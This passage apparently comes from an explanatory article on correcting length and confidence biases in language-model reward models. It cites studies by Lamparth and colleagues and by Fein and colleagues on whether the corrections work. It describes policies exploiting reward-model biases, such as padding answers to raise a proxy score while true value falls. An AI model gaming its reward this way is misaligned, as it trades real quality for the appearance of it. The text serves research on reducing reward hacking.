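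Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to establish a successful removal by the standard of their second theorem. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the decline appeared only in the re-tests just described. Another twelve found that true reward improved under the optimized policy but did not report how the other nuisance features changed. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on the policy's true reward. The field has tested its repairs too little to conclude that most of them fail.

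### When length carries value

One objection to all of these corrections is that some questions need long answers. Even where length has no value of its own, it can be evidence of thoroughness that the reward model can't measure well, and removing length's effect on the reward discards that evidence.

The objection is correct for a policy that mainly selects among the answers it already gives. In the worked example, where the reward model scores only length, the exact optimum raised true value by 0.6, while a policy that could only pad its answers lowered it by 0.2. Removing length from the score leaves nothing to optimize, so it prevents both the gain and the loss.

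Some real reward models have been overcorrected for length. Developers of several newer models curated the training data to reduce the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues found that these models were less likely to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one when the correct answer was wordy. Fein and colleagues' own correction, which removes a direction, also reduced this bias against wordy answers, so removing a direction does not always penalize length.

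A similar edit for stated confidence had opposite effects on two models. The measure was the correlation between the level of confidence a reward model preferred and whether it could identify the right answer. Removing the confidence direction completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the other, where confidence evidently contained useful information. Removing only half of the direction raised the first model's correlation to 0.33 and left the second's at 0.35.

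Lamparth and colleagues accept that length can be partly informative, and distinguish two reasons why a correction may lower true value. The correction may be too strong, or the feature it targets may itself contribute to quality. Weakening the correction will fix the first problem but generally not the second. Researchers can tell which problem they have by trying several strengths and measuring the true value of the resulting policies.

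Altered pairs answer the objection more precisely because they don't assume that length should have no effect. Unlike a single correction applied to every prompt, they can teach a reward model to penalize length in some cases and reward it in others. In the worked example, pairs that differ only in padding would teach the model to subtract 0.2 for each unit. If a user asked for a 2,000-word story, comparing a full-length version with a shortened one could show that length should have a positive weight.
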